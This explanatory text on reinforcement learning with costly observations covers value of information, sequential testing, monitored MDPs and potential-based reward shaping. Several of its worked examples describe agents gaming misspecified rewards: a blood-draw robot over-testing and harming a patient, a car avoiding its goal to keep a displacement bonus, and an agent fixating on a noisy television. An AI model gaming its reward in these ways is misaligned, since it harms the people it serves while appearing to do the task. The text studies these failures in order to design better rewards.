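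A cost that the reward includes can limit a correlated cost that it leaves out, but only if the included cost is large enough. Suppose the robot's reward subtracts a charge for the machine time that each draw uses, but leaves out the harm of 0.1 to the patient. The two costs are perfectly correlated because each rises by a fixed amount with every draw. If the charge is also 0.1, the robot draws once, as it should. If it chooses the number of draws in advance, a charge of 0.01 leads it to take 7 draws, a charge of 0.001 leads to 15, and a charge of 0.0001 leads to 25. The true totals are 0.27, −0.50 and −1.50 respectively. A faster analyser makes each test cheaper for the hospital but no less painful for the patient, so a reward that worked well with the old machine can cause serious harm with the new one.

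## How often is a costly test worth repeating?

A designer who penalizes the blood-draw robot for each draw must also decide what benefit to weigh against the penalty. The information robot measures that benefit in bits, but a draw helps the patient only if its result can lead to a better diagnosis.

The value of information is the rise in expected true payoff from deciding after an observation instead of before it. If *b* is the probability of illness, a robot that announces the likelier diagnosis is right with probability max(*b*, 1 − *b*). Write *b*′ for its belief after the next result. The value of one more draw, before subtracting its cost, is

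*V* = E[ max(*b*′, 1 − *b*′) ] − max(*b*, 1 − *b*).

The first draw raises the robot's accuracy from 0.5 to 0.8, so its value is 0.3. The second draw yields 0.18 bits, but its value is zero if testing must end there. The two results agree 68% of the time, and the robot's accuracy is then 94.1%. When they disagree, its accuracy is 50%. The average is 0.68 × 0.941 + 0.32 × 0.5 = 0.8, the same as after one draw.

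The second draw can be worth something if the robot is allowed to take a third. The first two results disagree 32% of the time, and a third draw is then worth 0.3, just as the first was. The option of a third draw therefore adds 0.096 to the expected accuracy, and the robot has that option only if it takes the second.

Like expected information gain, the value of information is never negative before subtracting the harm of testing, because the robot can always ignore a result. Unlike information gain, it depends on how much a correct diagnosis is worth. If a correct diagnosis were worth 100 instead of 1, every value above would be 100 times as large, but the number of bits would stay the same. When a correct diagnosis is worth 1, further testing can gain at most the current chance of a mistake. After two agreeing results that chance is 5.9%, so no plan for further testing is worthwhile if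 each draw does 0.1 of harm.

### Deriving the stopping rule

After each observation, a stopping rule determines whether to test again or decide. In this example, opposite results cancel, so the robot's belief depends only on the lead, which is how many more results point one way than the other.

Suppose the robot has a lead of one and a draw costs *c*. It can stop now and be right 80% of the time, or continue until it has a lead of two. Let *W* be the value of continuing. The next draw gives a lead of two with probability 0.68. Otherwise the lead falls to zero, and one more draw brings it back to one, where the robot is in the same position as before:

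*W* = −*c* + 0.68 × 0.941 + 0.32 × (*W* − *c*).

Solving for *W* gives 0.941 − 1.94*c*. The robot needs 1.94 more draws on average to raise its accuracy from 80% to 94%. The extra draws are worthwhile if 1.94*c* is less than 0.141, or *c* is less than about 0.073.

The same calculation gives the other thresholds. If a draw costs more than 0.3, the robot should guess without drawing. From about 0.073 to 0.3, it should draw once, and from about 0.023 to 0.073, it should keep drawing until one result leads by two. Below about 0.023, the required lead is three or more. The table gives the best rule at five costs.

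| Cost per draw | Stop at a lead of | Average draws | Correct diagnoses | True objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 0.700 |
| 0.03 | 2 | 2.9 | 94.1% | 0.853 |
| 0.01 | 3 | 4.8 | 98.5% | 0.936 |
| 0.001 | 5 | 8.3 | 99.90% | 0.991 |
| 0.0001 | 7 | 11.7 | 99.99% | 0.999 |

If each draw does 0.1 units of harm, taking twenty draws and a majority vote would give the right diagnosis 99.8% of the time but do 2 units of harm. The total would be about −1, compared with 0.7 for one draw.

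### Wald's sequential test

The statistician Abraham Wald developed rules of this kind during the Second World War. His sequential probability ratio test tracks the ratio of the probabilities of the results so far under two hypotheses. The tester continues while this ratio stays between a lower and an upper limit, and accepts the favoured hypothesis when it reaches either one. For the robot, a positive result is four times as probable if the patient is ill, so each positive result multiplies the ratio by 4 and each negative result divides it by 4. Stopping at a lead of two means stopping when the ratio reaches 16 or 1/16. In 1948, Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that no other test with error rates at least as low needs fewer observations on average.

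Wald's test takes the acceptable error rates as given, whereas the calculation above chooses them from the cost of a draw. With a lead of *m*, the chance of a correct diagnosis is

4^*m* / (4^*m* + 1),

and the average number of draws is

(*m* / 0.6) × (4^*m* − 1) / (4^*m* + 1).

Once *m* is more than 2 or 3, increasing it by one adds about 1.7 draws and divides the chance of a mistake by about four, so the cost per draw must fall about fourfold to justify each increase. In the long run, a tenfold fall in cost adds only about 2.8 draws. Total harm falls from 0.1 at the top of the table to about 0.001 at the bottom, even though the robot draws nearly twelve times as often.

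Deciding after each result whether to draw again is better than fixing the number of draws in advance. At a cost of 0.01, the best fixed number is seven, which gives 96.7% accuracy. The sequential rule averages fewer than five draws and reaches 98.5%.

A rule that requires a fixed level of confidence, whatever the cost, can still lead to endless testing. Suppose the robot knows that its faulty analyser repeats the first result, right or wrong. Its confidence stays at 80%, so it would never stop under a rule that requires 94%. *Certified Task-Conditioned Active Observability* (2026) avoids this by letting the tester abstain. Every action in its model has a positive cost, the designer limits how often the tester may abstain, and a problem that no policy can solve within the required limits has infinite cost. The designer can then see that such a problem needs a different test or a looser requirement.

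### Rewarding information as well

A robot that is penalized for each draw may still take the wrong number of draws if it is also rewarded for information. Suppose it earns 1 for a correct diagnosis and 1 for each bit of information, and loses 0.1 for each draw. The penalty now equals the full cost of a draw.

A robot that looks only one draw ahead draws again at a lead of one, because the next draw earns 0.18 for information and costs 0.1. At a lead of two, the next draw would earn only 0.065, so the robot stops. Its true total is then about 0.65 instead of 0.70.

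A robot that plans further ahead does worse. Its expected total, counting the reward for information, is 1.32 if it stops at a lead of two and 1.39 if it continues to a lead of three, so it continues. It takes 4.85 draws on average, and its true total is 0.50, the same as guessing without drawing any blood. To make this robot stop after one draw, the designer would have to reduce the reward for information below about 0.13 per bit.

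Designers may still have a good reason to reward information. A robot that looks only one draw ahead and earns nothing for information never takes the second draw, because that draw alone has no value. At a cost of 0.05 per draw, it earns 0.75, but it would earn 0.79 by continuing to a lead of two. With a reward of 0.5 per bit, the same robot correctly continues to a lead of two at a cost of 0.05 and stops after one draw at 0.1. The reward makes up for the robot's failure to plan further ahead, so a designer who later improves the planning should reduce the reward.

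*A Hybrid Model-Based and Model-Free Framework for Active Multi-View Viewpoint Optimization* (2026) combines the same elements in a sonar system that moves around an underwater object to identify it. The agent receives one reward for a correct, confident classification and another for information, minus a constant and a penalty for the distance moved. It can stop at any time. Whether such an agent stops at the right time depends on the size of the information reward as well as on the penalties.

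### Agents that pay to see their rewards

The robot can calculate these thresholds because it knows how accurate its test is and what a correct diagnosis is worth. Many learning agents have to learn what their actions are worth, which may itself require expensive measurements. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a clinical trial in which the rewards are patient outcomes that only expensive medical tests can measure. The paper's agent receives a reward for every action but sees that reward only if it pays a fixed charge *c*. It tries to maximize the total reward, seen and unseen, minus the total charges.

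In principle, the agent should pay *c* to see the reward whenever the expected value of seeing it exceeds *c*. In the simplest version of the problem, the agent repeatedly chooses among a few options whose average rewards do not change, and it knows how many rounds remain. Krueger and colleagues argue that the best strategy in this case is to pay for some number of rounds and then never again. If the agent declines to pay in one round, it starts the next knowing no more than before, with fewer rounds left to use anything it might learn.

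Calculating the exact value of observing is usually impractical, and agents that use shortcuts tend to stop too early. A single observation rarely changes which option looks best, so an agent that considers one observation at a time often gives it no value, as the short-sighted robot did with the second draw. Krueger and colleagues therefore estimate how many observations in a row would be needed to change which option looks best. The agent observes only if the total charge for that many is less than a chosen multiple of what it expects to lose by committing now.

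Krueger and colleagues tested this rule over 10,000 rounds with charges of 2 and 50 per observation. It never quite beat the best of the other methods, but it was more reliable across the two charges. They attribute the sometimes poor results of two other methods to the fact that those methods ignored the charge when deciding whether to look.

In a second set of experiments, agents moved through small mazes for 4,096 episodes and paid 1 or 10 to see a reward. One method set the number of observations of each reward to

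*N* = *k* × (episodes left) × (value of information) / *c*,

with *k* equal to 1. If knowing a reward is worth 0.01 per episode, this formula allows about 41 observations at a charge of 1 and 4 at a charge of 10. Repeated observation can pay here because the agent uses the knowledge again in every later episode, whereas the blood-draw robot diagnoses its patient once.

This method did well in a maze where every route passed through the same early squares, because it did not check rewards it could not avoid. In a simple chain of ten squares, it collected higher rewards than its rivals but did worse overall because it incurred too many penalties for looking. When the penalty was high, never looking did remarkably well in the chain. Krueger and colleagues warn against treating these results as a rigorous evaluation. In *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Schulze and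 Evans (2018) addressed the same problem with a method that plans by searching through possible futures.

*Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, an essay by Vanessa Kosoy, replaces the single fixed penalty with an experiment. The agent never sees its reward directly, but it can get an unbiased estimate of the reward for a state by carrying out a series of actions starting from that state. The experiment may take time or spoil the result. In one example, an agent uses levers to shape scrap metal inside a closed box. It can open a shutter to see the metal, but doing so makes the machinery move chaotically and ruins the shape. The agent must keep the shutter closed most of the time to achieve its goal.

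Kosoy proves a bound on how much such an agent loses compared with one that knew its environment from the start. The bound depends on how long an experiment is expected to take and how varied the possible reward functions are. It applies to an agent that can see the state but does not know what it is worth. It also assumes that no action leads to an irreversible loss, so it does not cover a test that could kill the patient.

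### Rewards that only sometimes appear

An agent may be unable to see its reward even if it accepts a penalty for looking, because the sensor is broken or the human supervisor has gone home. *Beyond Optimism* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) studies environments in which a separate part, the monitor, determines which rewards the agent can see. In several experiments, the agent takes a penalty of 0.2 to see a reward, whether it asks directly, switches the monitor on or consults an expert. A large coin is worth 1, and small coins that may distract the agent are worth 0.1. Once the agent knows where the large coin is, the best policy is to collect it without taking the penalty for looking.

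A common way to make agents explore is optimism, assuming that anything untried is excellent until experience shows otherwise. This fails when rewards are hidden. An optimistic agent can walk to the nearest coin, see no reward and keep its high estimate. Pressing the button that reveals rewards has a known cost and no apparent benefit, so the agent never presses it. Parisi and colleagues instead send the agent to whatever combination of situation and action it has tried least, regardless of expected reward. Over 100 runs of each setting, this was the only method they tested that learned to collect the large coin in the great majority of cases.

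The charge affects the policy the agent eventually learns, but not how it explores. The agent tries costly actions because it has rarely tried them, regardless of the charge. Parisi and colleagues report that during training it kept exploring and incurring charges to see rewards even after it had learned the best policy. They prove that the share of time spent exploring falls towards zero, but the number of visits to each action still grows without limit, roughly as the logarithm of time. These repeated visits may be acceptable when the action carries a charge of 0.2 in a maze, but if it injures a patient, the designer would need the charge to affect exploration too.

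*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) deals with rewards that the agent can never see. A typical exploration bonus shrinks as the agent observes an action's reward more often. If the reward never appears, the bonus stays at full size and the agent never stops trying to see the reward. The paper's method makes the agent assume the worst about any reward it has never seen, and sets aside a slowly growing number of training episodes for trying to observe new ones.

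Their agent loses 0.2 reward for every step that the monitor is on. In one maze, a working monitor showed rewards only 5% of the time, and some squares had a reward of −10 that the agent could never see. The agent learned to reach the treasure and avoid those squares, though more slowly than with a reliable monitor. Telling the agent in advance how the monitor worked reduced the training steps needed by about 30%. The method beat Parisi and colleagues' on 43 of 48 benchmarks and did about equally well on the other five.

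Kazemipour and colleagues also prove the first bound for this kind of problem on how long an agent can go on doing badly. With high probability, the number of steps on which its policy falls more than ε short of the target is at most proportional, apart from logarithmic factors, to

(states × actions × episode length) / ( ε³ (1 − γ)⁵ ρ ),

where ρ is the smallest nonzero chance of seeing a reward. Lowering ρ from 1 to 0.05 makes the bound 20 times as large. At γ = 0.99, the value used in their experiments, the term (1 − γ)⁵ multiplies the bound by ten billion, so it guarantees that poor behaviour ends but gives no useful estimate of when.

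The method counts visits to each situation, so it is limited to small worlds. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) notes that visiting every combination often enough becomes infeasible as their number grows, and studies agents that estimate unseen rewards from those seen in similar situations.

### Paying to see the state

An agent may also know its rewards but have to give up some reward to see what state it is in. *Active Measure Reinforcement Learning for Observation Cost Minimization* (Bellinger, Coles and colleagues, 2020) subtracts a penalty for observations from the agent's reward. Its agent learned about as fast as standard methods and had more reward left after the penalty. *Balancing Information with Observation Costs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bellinger, Drozdyuk and colleagues, 2021) adapts the idea to widely used learning programs. At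 each step, the agent chooses an action and whether to measure the result. If it doesn't measure, it sees the last measured state again, marked as out of date.

One test used Cartpole, a simulation in which the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright for up to 200 steps. The cost of measuring was set at 0, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3 per step. When the cost was 0, the agent measured at every step. The table shows the median of the best scores over ten trials.

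| Charge per measurement | Score if the agent measures every step | Score achieved |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 180 | 190.03 |
| 0.2 | 160 | 180.07 |
| 0.3 | 140 | 170.10 |

These scores correspond to about 100 measurements in 200 steps, or one every second step, at all three charges. Tripling the charge did not reduce measurement because the agent had no memory and could manage at most one step without a fresh measurement. A version with memory needed only a few measurements per episode at a charge of 0.3, though its results varied more between trials. A higher charge reduces measurement only if the agent has another way to keep track of what it needs to know.

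The need for measurement also changed during a task. In a simulated moon landing, the agent measured at every step at first, then at every second step, and not at all near the ground. A fixed limit on measurements per minute could not match that pattern.

Existing kinds of learning program can still be used when the reward includes the cost of a test. *Reinforcement Learning with Action-Triggered Observations* (2025) describes the general construction, in which each action has two versions, one with an observation and one without, and the reward for the version with an observation includes the observation's cost.

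Another design penalizes repetition itself. In *Model-Free Runtime Measurement of Task-Relevant Information* (2026), one of the comparison agents loses two units for repeating an action within an episode, and two more when it has learned almost nothing. The researchers multiply these units by 0.143 so that an agent acting at random receives the same average penalty as it would under another penalty in the study. The agent therefore loses 0.286 for repeating an action, however much harm the action does. In a hospital, this penalty would not apply to a first blood draw even if it injured the patient, but it would discourage a harmless second temperature reading.

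### When measuring changes what happens next

Some measurements cause delayed harm. *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) considers HeartSteps, a phone app that encourages people to be active. The app can send a survey to find out how committed a user is, which helps it decide whether to suggest a walk. Too many surveys make the user less engaged, and the suggestions then work less well.

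The agent receives no immediate penalty for a survey. Its reward depends only on the states that follow, so the survey's harm lowers the reward by making those states worse. Here the state includes the damage, unlike the blood-draw robot's patient file, which looked the same after one draw or fifty. Gao and colleagues prove that the advantage of measuring is the sum of two parts. The immediate part comes from making a better decision now and is never negative. The delayed part comes from how the measurement changes the future, and it can be negative enough to outweigh the first.

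The paper tested a learning agent that chose when to send surveys, using simulations based on 42 HeartSteps users and repeating each experiment 50 times. When surveys did no harm, sending one every day worked best, and the learning agent did almost as well. When surveys did harm, the learning agent did significantly better than the alternatives in some settings. In others, never sending a survey was best, partly because the learning agent had to send some to learn that they were harmful. The paper is inconsistent about which level of harm favoured which agent, so the results do not give a clear threshold.

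Gao and colleagues also note that an agent may need to measure a user's commitment indefinitely, like the drifting blood-sugar level, even if it knows exactly how that commitment tends to change.

### Information-directed sampling

The methods above subtract costs from rewards. Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling*, propose dividing instead. Their agent faces a long series of choices and wants to lose as little as possible while it learns which action is best. For each way of choosing an action, it calculates the expected regret Δ, which is how much less reward it expects than the best action would bring, and the expected information gain *g* about which action is best. It then makes the choice that minimises

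Δ² / *g*.

An action with twice the regret must therefore yield four times as much information to be equally attractive. The agent may randomize among actions, and Russo and Van Roy show that it never needs more than two.

The loss from an action counts toward its regret. Suppose that the only loss from a medical test is its harm, and that a biopsy is more informative than a first blood draw but does 10 units of harm. The ratio is about 0.036 for the blood draw and 188 for the biopsy, so the agent draws blood. If the designer leaves out the harm and counts only a minute of lost time for each test, the agent prefers the biopsy.

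Measuring information about the best action, rather than about everything unknown, prevents one kind of needless testing. In one of Russo and Van Roy's examples, a shop can show a customer any selection of *n* products. The customer picks a favourite from the selection, worth 1 if it is their first choice overall, 1/2 if it is their second, 1/3 if it is their third, and so on. The shop doesn't know the customer's ranking, but it doesn't need to, because showing everything always earns 1. An agent that maximises reward plus λ times its information about the full ranking shows everything once, then removes the favourite to discover the second choice, and so on. It stops in the first round *k* for which

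λ ln(*n* + 1 − *k*) < 1 − 1/*k*.

With 100 products and λ = 1, it runs 97 unnecessary experiments and loses about 93 units of reward. Information-directed sampling runs none, because the agent already knows that showing everything is best.

Another of their examples shows how valuing one observation at a time can stop an agent from learning. One action gives a reward of 1 half the time. A second gives the same reward either 3/4 or 1/4 of the time, and the agent starts with a 1/4 probability that the higher rate is correct. A single success with the second action would only make the two look equally good, so the agent never tries it. Over 10,000 rounds, it earns an average of 625 less than if it had always chosen the better action. Information-directed sampling always gives the second action some chance of being chosen.

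Information about the best action can still have no value. For the blood-draw robot, the best action is the correct diagnosis, so the second draw yields 0.18 bits about it even when testing must end there and the draw has no value. Russo and Van Roy designed their method for long series of decisions, in which the agent can combine what it learns now with later observations. They prove that the method's regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, with a bound that depends on the agent's initial uncertainty about which action is best. This guarantee is of little use when a patient needs one diagnosis after one or two draws.

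### Active inference

Active inference, a theory of behaviour that the neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues developed, adds information gain to a measure of how well the expected outcomes match the agent's preferences. The designer expresses these preferences as a probability distribution *P*, in which better outcomes have higher probability. In a common version, the agent chooses the plan with the highest value of

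expected information gain + E[ ln *P*(outcomes) ].

Researchers usually reverse the sign and call the result expected free energy, which the agent minimises. The designer represents an action's cost in the agent's preferences. If the designer includes the patient's pain among the outcomes and gives painful outcomes a lower probability in those preferences, a blood draw lowers the second term. If the designer leaves pain out, the agent has the same reason as the information robot to keep drawing blood.

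Both terms are in nats, so the strength of the preferences determines how much harm the agent will accept for information. If the designer multiplies the net-benefit robot's payoffs by a number κ and uses the results as log probabilities, the whole score divided by κ equals the net-benefit robot's reward plus 1/κ for each nat of information. The earlier limit of 0.13 per bit is about 0.19 per nat, so a robot that plans ahead stops after one draw only if κ is above about 5.2, which means the preferences must make a correct diagnosis nearly 190 times as probable as a wrong one. With weaker preferences, the robot draws too much blood even though its designer has weighted the pain correctly against the value of the diagnosis.

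## Can a reward be built so that repetition earns nothing?

A bonus for information made the blood-draw robot take too many draws unless the designer kept the bonus small. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell described a form of bonus that cannot change which behaviour is best, however large it is. The designer gives each state *s* a score Φ(*s*), called its potential. When the agent moves from *s* to *s*′, it receives the task's own reward plus

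*F* = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*).

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that with potential-based shaping, any policy that is best with the bonus is also best without it, and vice versa. The theorem covers tasks that go on forever with a discount factor below 1, and tasks that end in a single state that the agent can't leave and that gives no further reward. They also proved that, without further assumptions about the task, an added reward of any other form may make a worse policy look best.

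### Adding up the bonus

Suppose the agent passes through the states *s*₀, *s*₁, …, *s*_N. The discounted total of its bonuses is

[γΦ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)] + γ[γΦ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)] + … + γ^(*N*−1) [γΦ(*s*_N) − Φ(*s*_(N−1))]

= γ^*N* Φ(*s*_N) − Φ(*s*₀).

Every potential between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) explains that the term for the last state vanishes over an endless run if γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. Only the term for the starting state, −Φ(*s*₀), remains, and the agent's actions can't change it.

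For the confirmation robot that can reopen files, let a confirmed file have potential 1 and an open file potential 0, with γ = 0.9. Confirming the file earns 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9. Reopening it on the next step earns 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1, which is worth −0.9 after one step of discounting, so the round trip earns nothing. If the robot leaves the file confirmed instead, it loses 0.1 at every step, and those losses also add up to 0.9 after discounting. A robot that never confirms the file earns 0 as well. The bonus alone therefore gives the robot no reason to repeat the loop or even to confirm the file once, so the reason to confirm it has to come from the task's own reward.

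The table shows how much the robot gains by reopening and reconfirming a confirmed file forever instead of leaving it alone. Rewards are timed as in the earlier calculation of this loop.

| Reward for confirmation | No penalty for draws | Penalty of 0.1 per draw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 on each entry | +4.26 | +3.84 |
| Potential-based | 0 | −0.43 |

The robot has a reason to stop drawing blood only if the designer both replaces the reward on each entry with a potential and adds a penalty. With the potential alone, continuing and stopping are tied, so the robot might still draw blood forever. It certainly would if the designer added the penalty but kept the reward on each entry.

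Klassen presents the proof in terms of the value of each action, meaning the expected total reward from taking that action and then acting as well as possible. Adding the bonus lowers the value of every action in state *s* by the same amount, Φ(*s*), so their order stays the same. It also lowers the value of every policy in *s* by Φ(*s*), so nearly optimal policies remain nearly optimal.

A bonus that doesn't change the best policy can still speed up learning. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with this bonus makes the same updates as a learner without it that starts with value estimates based on the potential. The potential therefore acts as an initial guess that experience can correct. If each state's potential equaled its true value, every state would have a value of zero once the bonus was added, leaving little to learn.

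### When the episode ends

Many learning programs stop each attempt after a fixed number of steps or when the agent reaches one of several final states. The term γ^*N* Φ(*s*_N) then remains, and the agent can influence it by choosing where to finish. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two final states. One gives a reward of 100 and has potential 10, while the other gives no reward but has potential 1,000. From a state with potential 0, the agent earns 100 + 10γ by entering the first and 1,000γ by entering the second. It chooses the state with no reward whenever γ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1.

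Grześ's remedy is to set the potential to zero in whichever state the attempt stops. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that this works because each step normally subtracts the potential that the previous step added, but no step follows the last one to subtract what it added. With the remedy, the agent in Grześ's example earns 100 in one final state and 0 in the other, as it should. An earlier proposal, to give no bonus on the last step, fails because the states just before the end may also have different potentials.

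The remedy has a drawback when the task's reward is rare. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) notes that if the only reward is at a goal, every attempt that misses the goal has the same total reward. The agent can't tell from these totals which attempt came closest.

The remedy also determines whether the information robot has anything to maximise. Suppose the potential is minus the robot's uncertainty in bits and rewards are not discounted. If the last belief keeps its potential, the total bonus is the uncertainty removed during the visit, and the robot draws blood for as long as it can. If the designer sets the last potential to zero, the last step adds a bonus of one unit for each bit of uncertainty that remains. The total bonus is then 1 on every visit, so a robot with no other reward is indifferent between a hundred draws and none.

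### Rewarding an agent for what it has learned

A bonus for exploration usually depends on the agent's past as well as its present state. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, therefore define potentials over the whole history of states, actions and rewards. They treat learning as a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process (BAMDP), a decision problem in which the agent doesn't know which of several possible worlds it is in and its history is part of the state. A policy for a BAMDP is a complete learning algorithm because it specifies what to do after every possible history.

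Lidayan and colleagues give the example of a caterpillar on a weed that provides 21 units of food per step. A nearby bush has a 10% chance of providing 150 per step and otherwise provides nothing, and each move between the plants uses up 5. With a discount factor of γ = 0.95, staying on the weed is worth 420, while checking the bush and returning if it is empty is worth about 600. A learner that compares only fixed plans ignores the option of returning, so it values the bush at 280 and never goes there. Lidayan and colleagues argue that many common learning programs undervalue information in this way, and that a bonus can correct for it.

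Their Theorem 4.2 extends the 1999 result to these problems. A bonus leaves the best learning algorithm unchanged in every such problem if and only if the bonus is the discounted change in a potential over histories. This result is useful in meta-learning, where one program trains another to learn.

The researchers tested this with a game with two levers, one that paid out 10% of the time and another 90%. A small neural network had ten pulls to find and use the better lever, and then the levers were reassigned at random. A second program, the meta-learner, adjusted the network over many games. Without a bonus, the meta-learner at first produced networks that switched levers too often, and it corrected this only gradually. The researchers then added a bonus based on a potential equal to the number of times the network had pulled whichever lever paid out first, with the potential set to zero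 after the tenth pull. The networks improved faster and still reached the best strategy.

Using the same count directly as a reward failed. Occasionally the poor lever paid out first, and the network then got the most reward by continuing to pull it, whatever happened afterwards. The meta-learner converged on networks that stuck too readily with the first lever to pay out. The results are averages over ten training runs for each kind of reward.

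### Potentials that never fall

In most reinforcement learning, an agent is trained to find a good policy in one world, and its training history carries over from one attempt to the next. The potential at the end of an attempt then depends on everything the agent has learned so far. Lidayan and colleagues' Theorem 4.3 covers this case if the potential is bounded and never falls. For any ε above zero, after enough training, any policy that maximises the reward with the bonus is within ε of the best policy for the task's own reward.

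The proof starts from the same sum. Over an attempt of *N* steps that starts with history *h*ₜ, the bonuses total

γ^*N* φ(*h*ₜ₊ₙ) − φ(*h*ₜ), with *n* = *N*,

where φ is the potential of a history. A quantity that never falls and has an upper limit must eventually level off. After that, the policy the agent has settled on can gain less than ε from further rises, and no alternative can lower the potential. The bonus can therefore hide a disadvantage of at most ε.

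The theorem doesn't bound how long this takes. A potential that runs from 0 to 1 can rise by 0.01 or more at most 100 times, but a long time may pass between rises, and nothing limits the harm the agent does while looking for the next one.

The proof also requires all attempts to have the same length. By this reference's calculation, if the potential has levelled off at 10 and γ = 0.99, an attempt of 200 steps loses 8.66 in bonuses and one of 100 steps loses 6.34. The agent would gain 2.32 by finishing early, which could lead a medical robot to make a hasty diagnosis. Lidayan and colleagues correct for this by adding, at the last step, all the bonuses the agent would have received if the attempt had run to its full length.

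In one experiment, one of 100 levers gave a reward of 10 and the rest gave nothing. The potential was the number of different levers the agent had tried. Averaged over 32 runs, agents with a bonus based on this potential tried more levers than agents without one, and they still learned to pull the right lever at every step. Once an agent has tried all 100 levers, the bonus is 0.9 × 100 − 100 = −10 whichever lever it pulls, so the bonus no longer affects its choice.

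The researchers compared this with a reward for variety, equal to ten times the entropy of the last ten pulls. Agents given the variety reward kept switching between the right lever and others. If the entropy is in nats, pulling ten different levers in a row earns 23 per step, more than twice the reward for the right lever.

In the Mountain Car simulation, a car in a valley must reach a flag on one slope, but first has to build up speed by climbing the opposite slope. It receives a reward of −1 at each step, and the attempt ends at the flag or after 200 steps. Lidayan and colleagues tried three bonuses based on the car's displacement (its horizontal distance from the lowest point) and averaged ten runs for each.

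When they rewarded displacement directly, the car climbed further early in training but eventually learned to avoid the flag. They had multiplied the displacement by four, so each step the car spent more than 0.25 units from the bottom gained it more reward than the 1 it lost, and reaching the flag would have ended those gains. A similar reward for every step in a state kept the confirmation robot from announcing its diagnosis.

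Using displacement as an ordinary potential removed the incentive to avoid the flag but didn't help the car learn. The researchers suggest that the penalties for rolling back down may have cancelled the encouragement to climb. Using the greatest displacement so far, smoothed over time, worked best, because rolling back no longer lowered the potential. The car learned to reach the flag sooner. The size of the multiplier affects whether the direct reward makes the car learn the wrong behavior, but with a potential of this kind it doesn't affect whether the final policy is right.

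### Converting curiosity

A prediction-error bonus can't serve as a potential under Theorem 4.3, because the error rises when the agent turns to a noisy television and falls when it looks away. Lidayan and colleagues replace it with two potentials. One is the error of a fixed model on the current state, which draws the agent towards unfamiliar places. The other is the best accuracy the agent's learning model has achieved so far on a fixed set of examples. The designer may occasionally update the fixed model and the examples, but only between attempts.

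If the fixed model rates the television as unfamiliar, the agent gets a bonus for going there, but it loses that bonus when it leaves and earns nothing more by staying. Watching random channels can't keep improving the learning model's accuracy either.

The researchers tested this in a row of eight states. The agent started at one end, the only task reward was at the other, and a television near the start switched the agent at random between two neighbouring states. With a large enough prediction-error bonus, the agent reliably learned to watch the television and collected almost none of the reward. With the converted bonus, it learned to reach the reward sooner than an agent with no bonus, and each potential also helped on its own. The test shows that the conversion can work, but the world is tiny, and the researchers chose the fixed model's errors and the examples by hand.

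### Does information gain meet the condition?

Lidayan and colleagues name information gain as a bonus that naturally fits Theorem 4.3. They write it as the change in a potential equal to minus the entropy of the agent's belief. But this potential can fall, for example from −0.722 back to −1 when a second blood draw contradicts the first.

Entropy falls on average, but only if the average uses the agent's own probabilities for what it will see. The theorem concerns one actual world, where entropy can rise on average. Suppose the patient is ill, but a misleading first result has left the robot 80% sure that the patient is well. The next result will be positive 80% of the time, raising entropy to 1 bit, and negative 20% of the time, lowering it to 0.323 bits. On average, entropy rises from 0.722 to 0.865 bits.

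The proof requires that no policy lower the potential in expectation, but here one more draw does. A learner that learns from the bonuses it actually receives could therefore settle on not checking the wrong diagnosis, because checking it would lose 0.14 bits on average. The theorem as stated doesn't rule this out for information gain.

The highest certainty reached so far meets the condition, as long as the agent has finitely many possibilities to distinguish. It stays at −0.722 after the contradictory result, and it can rise by at most one bit in total over any number of draws. The agent with the pack of cards earns nothing by shuffling, since it was already certain of the order at the start. The disadvantage is that the robot keeps credit for certainty it may since have lost, and earns no reward for regaining it.

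The number of different situations the agent has visited also qualifies in a finite world, but the running total of the 1/√*n* count bonuses doesn't, because it has no upper limit.

### Taking the bonus back at the end

Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, deal with episode ends differently. Their method needs no potential chosen in advance. The agent receives an ordinary exploration bonus at every step until the last, when it loses the whole discounted total. If *F*ₙ is the bonus at step *n* and the last action is at step *N* − 1, the adjustment is

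−Σₙ γ^(*n* + 1 − *N*) *F*ₙ, summed from *n* = 0 to *N* − 2.

Suppose the confirmation robot earns 1 at steps 0, 2 and 4, with γ = 0.9, and the visit ends at step 5. The three rewards total 2.47 when discounted to the start of the visit. The robot loses 4.18 at the end, which also discounts to 2.47, so it gains nothing from the extra confirmations.

Forbes and colleagues prove that this preserves the best policies if no bonus depends on later actions. The proof covers prediction error and RND but not empowerment, a bonus for being in states where the agent's actions strongly influence what happens next. They also point out that exploration bonuses are usually positive, so the large deduction can teach the agent that its actions near the end were bad, which takes time to unlearn. A normalised version subtracts the average bonus at each step, which keeps the final adjustment near zero on average.

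They tested both versions in a small grid where the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. The bonus shrank each time the agent returned to the same position within an attempt. Each table cell gives the millions of training steps needed to reach a stable policy, followed by the average length of an attempt under that policy, where shorter is better.

| Reward | Weak bonus | Medium bonus | Strong bonus |
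|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised deduction | 1.67; 36.4 | 1.67; 51.8 | 1.26; 51.2 |
| Bonus with no deduction | 1.46; 37.3 | 2.88; 60.5 | 6.07; 62.0 |
| Deduction without normalising | 2.29; 37.1 | not reached | not reached |
| No bonus | 2.95; 35.9 | not reached | not reached |

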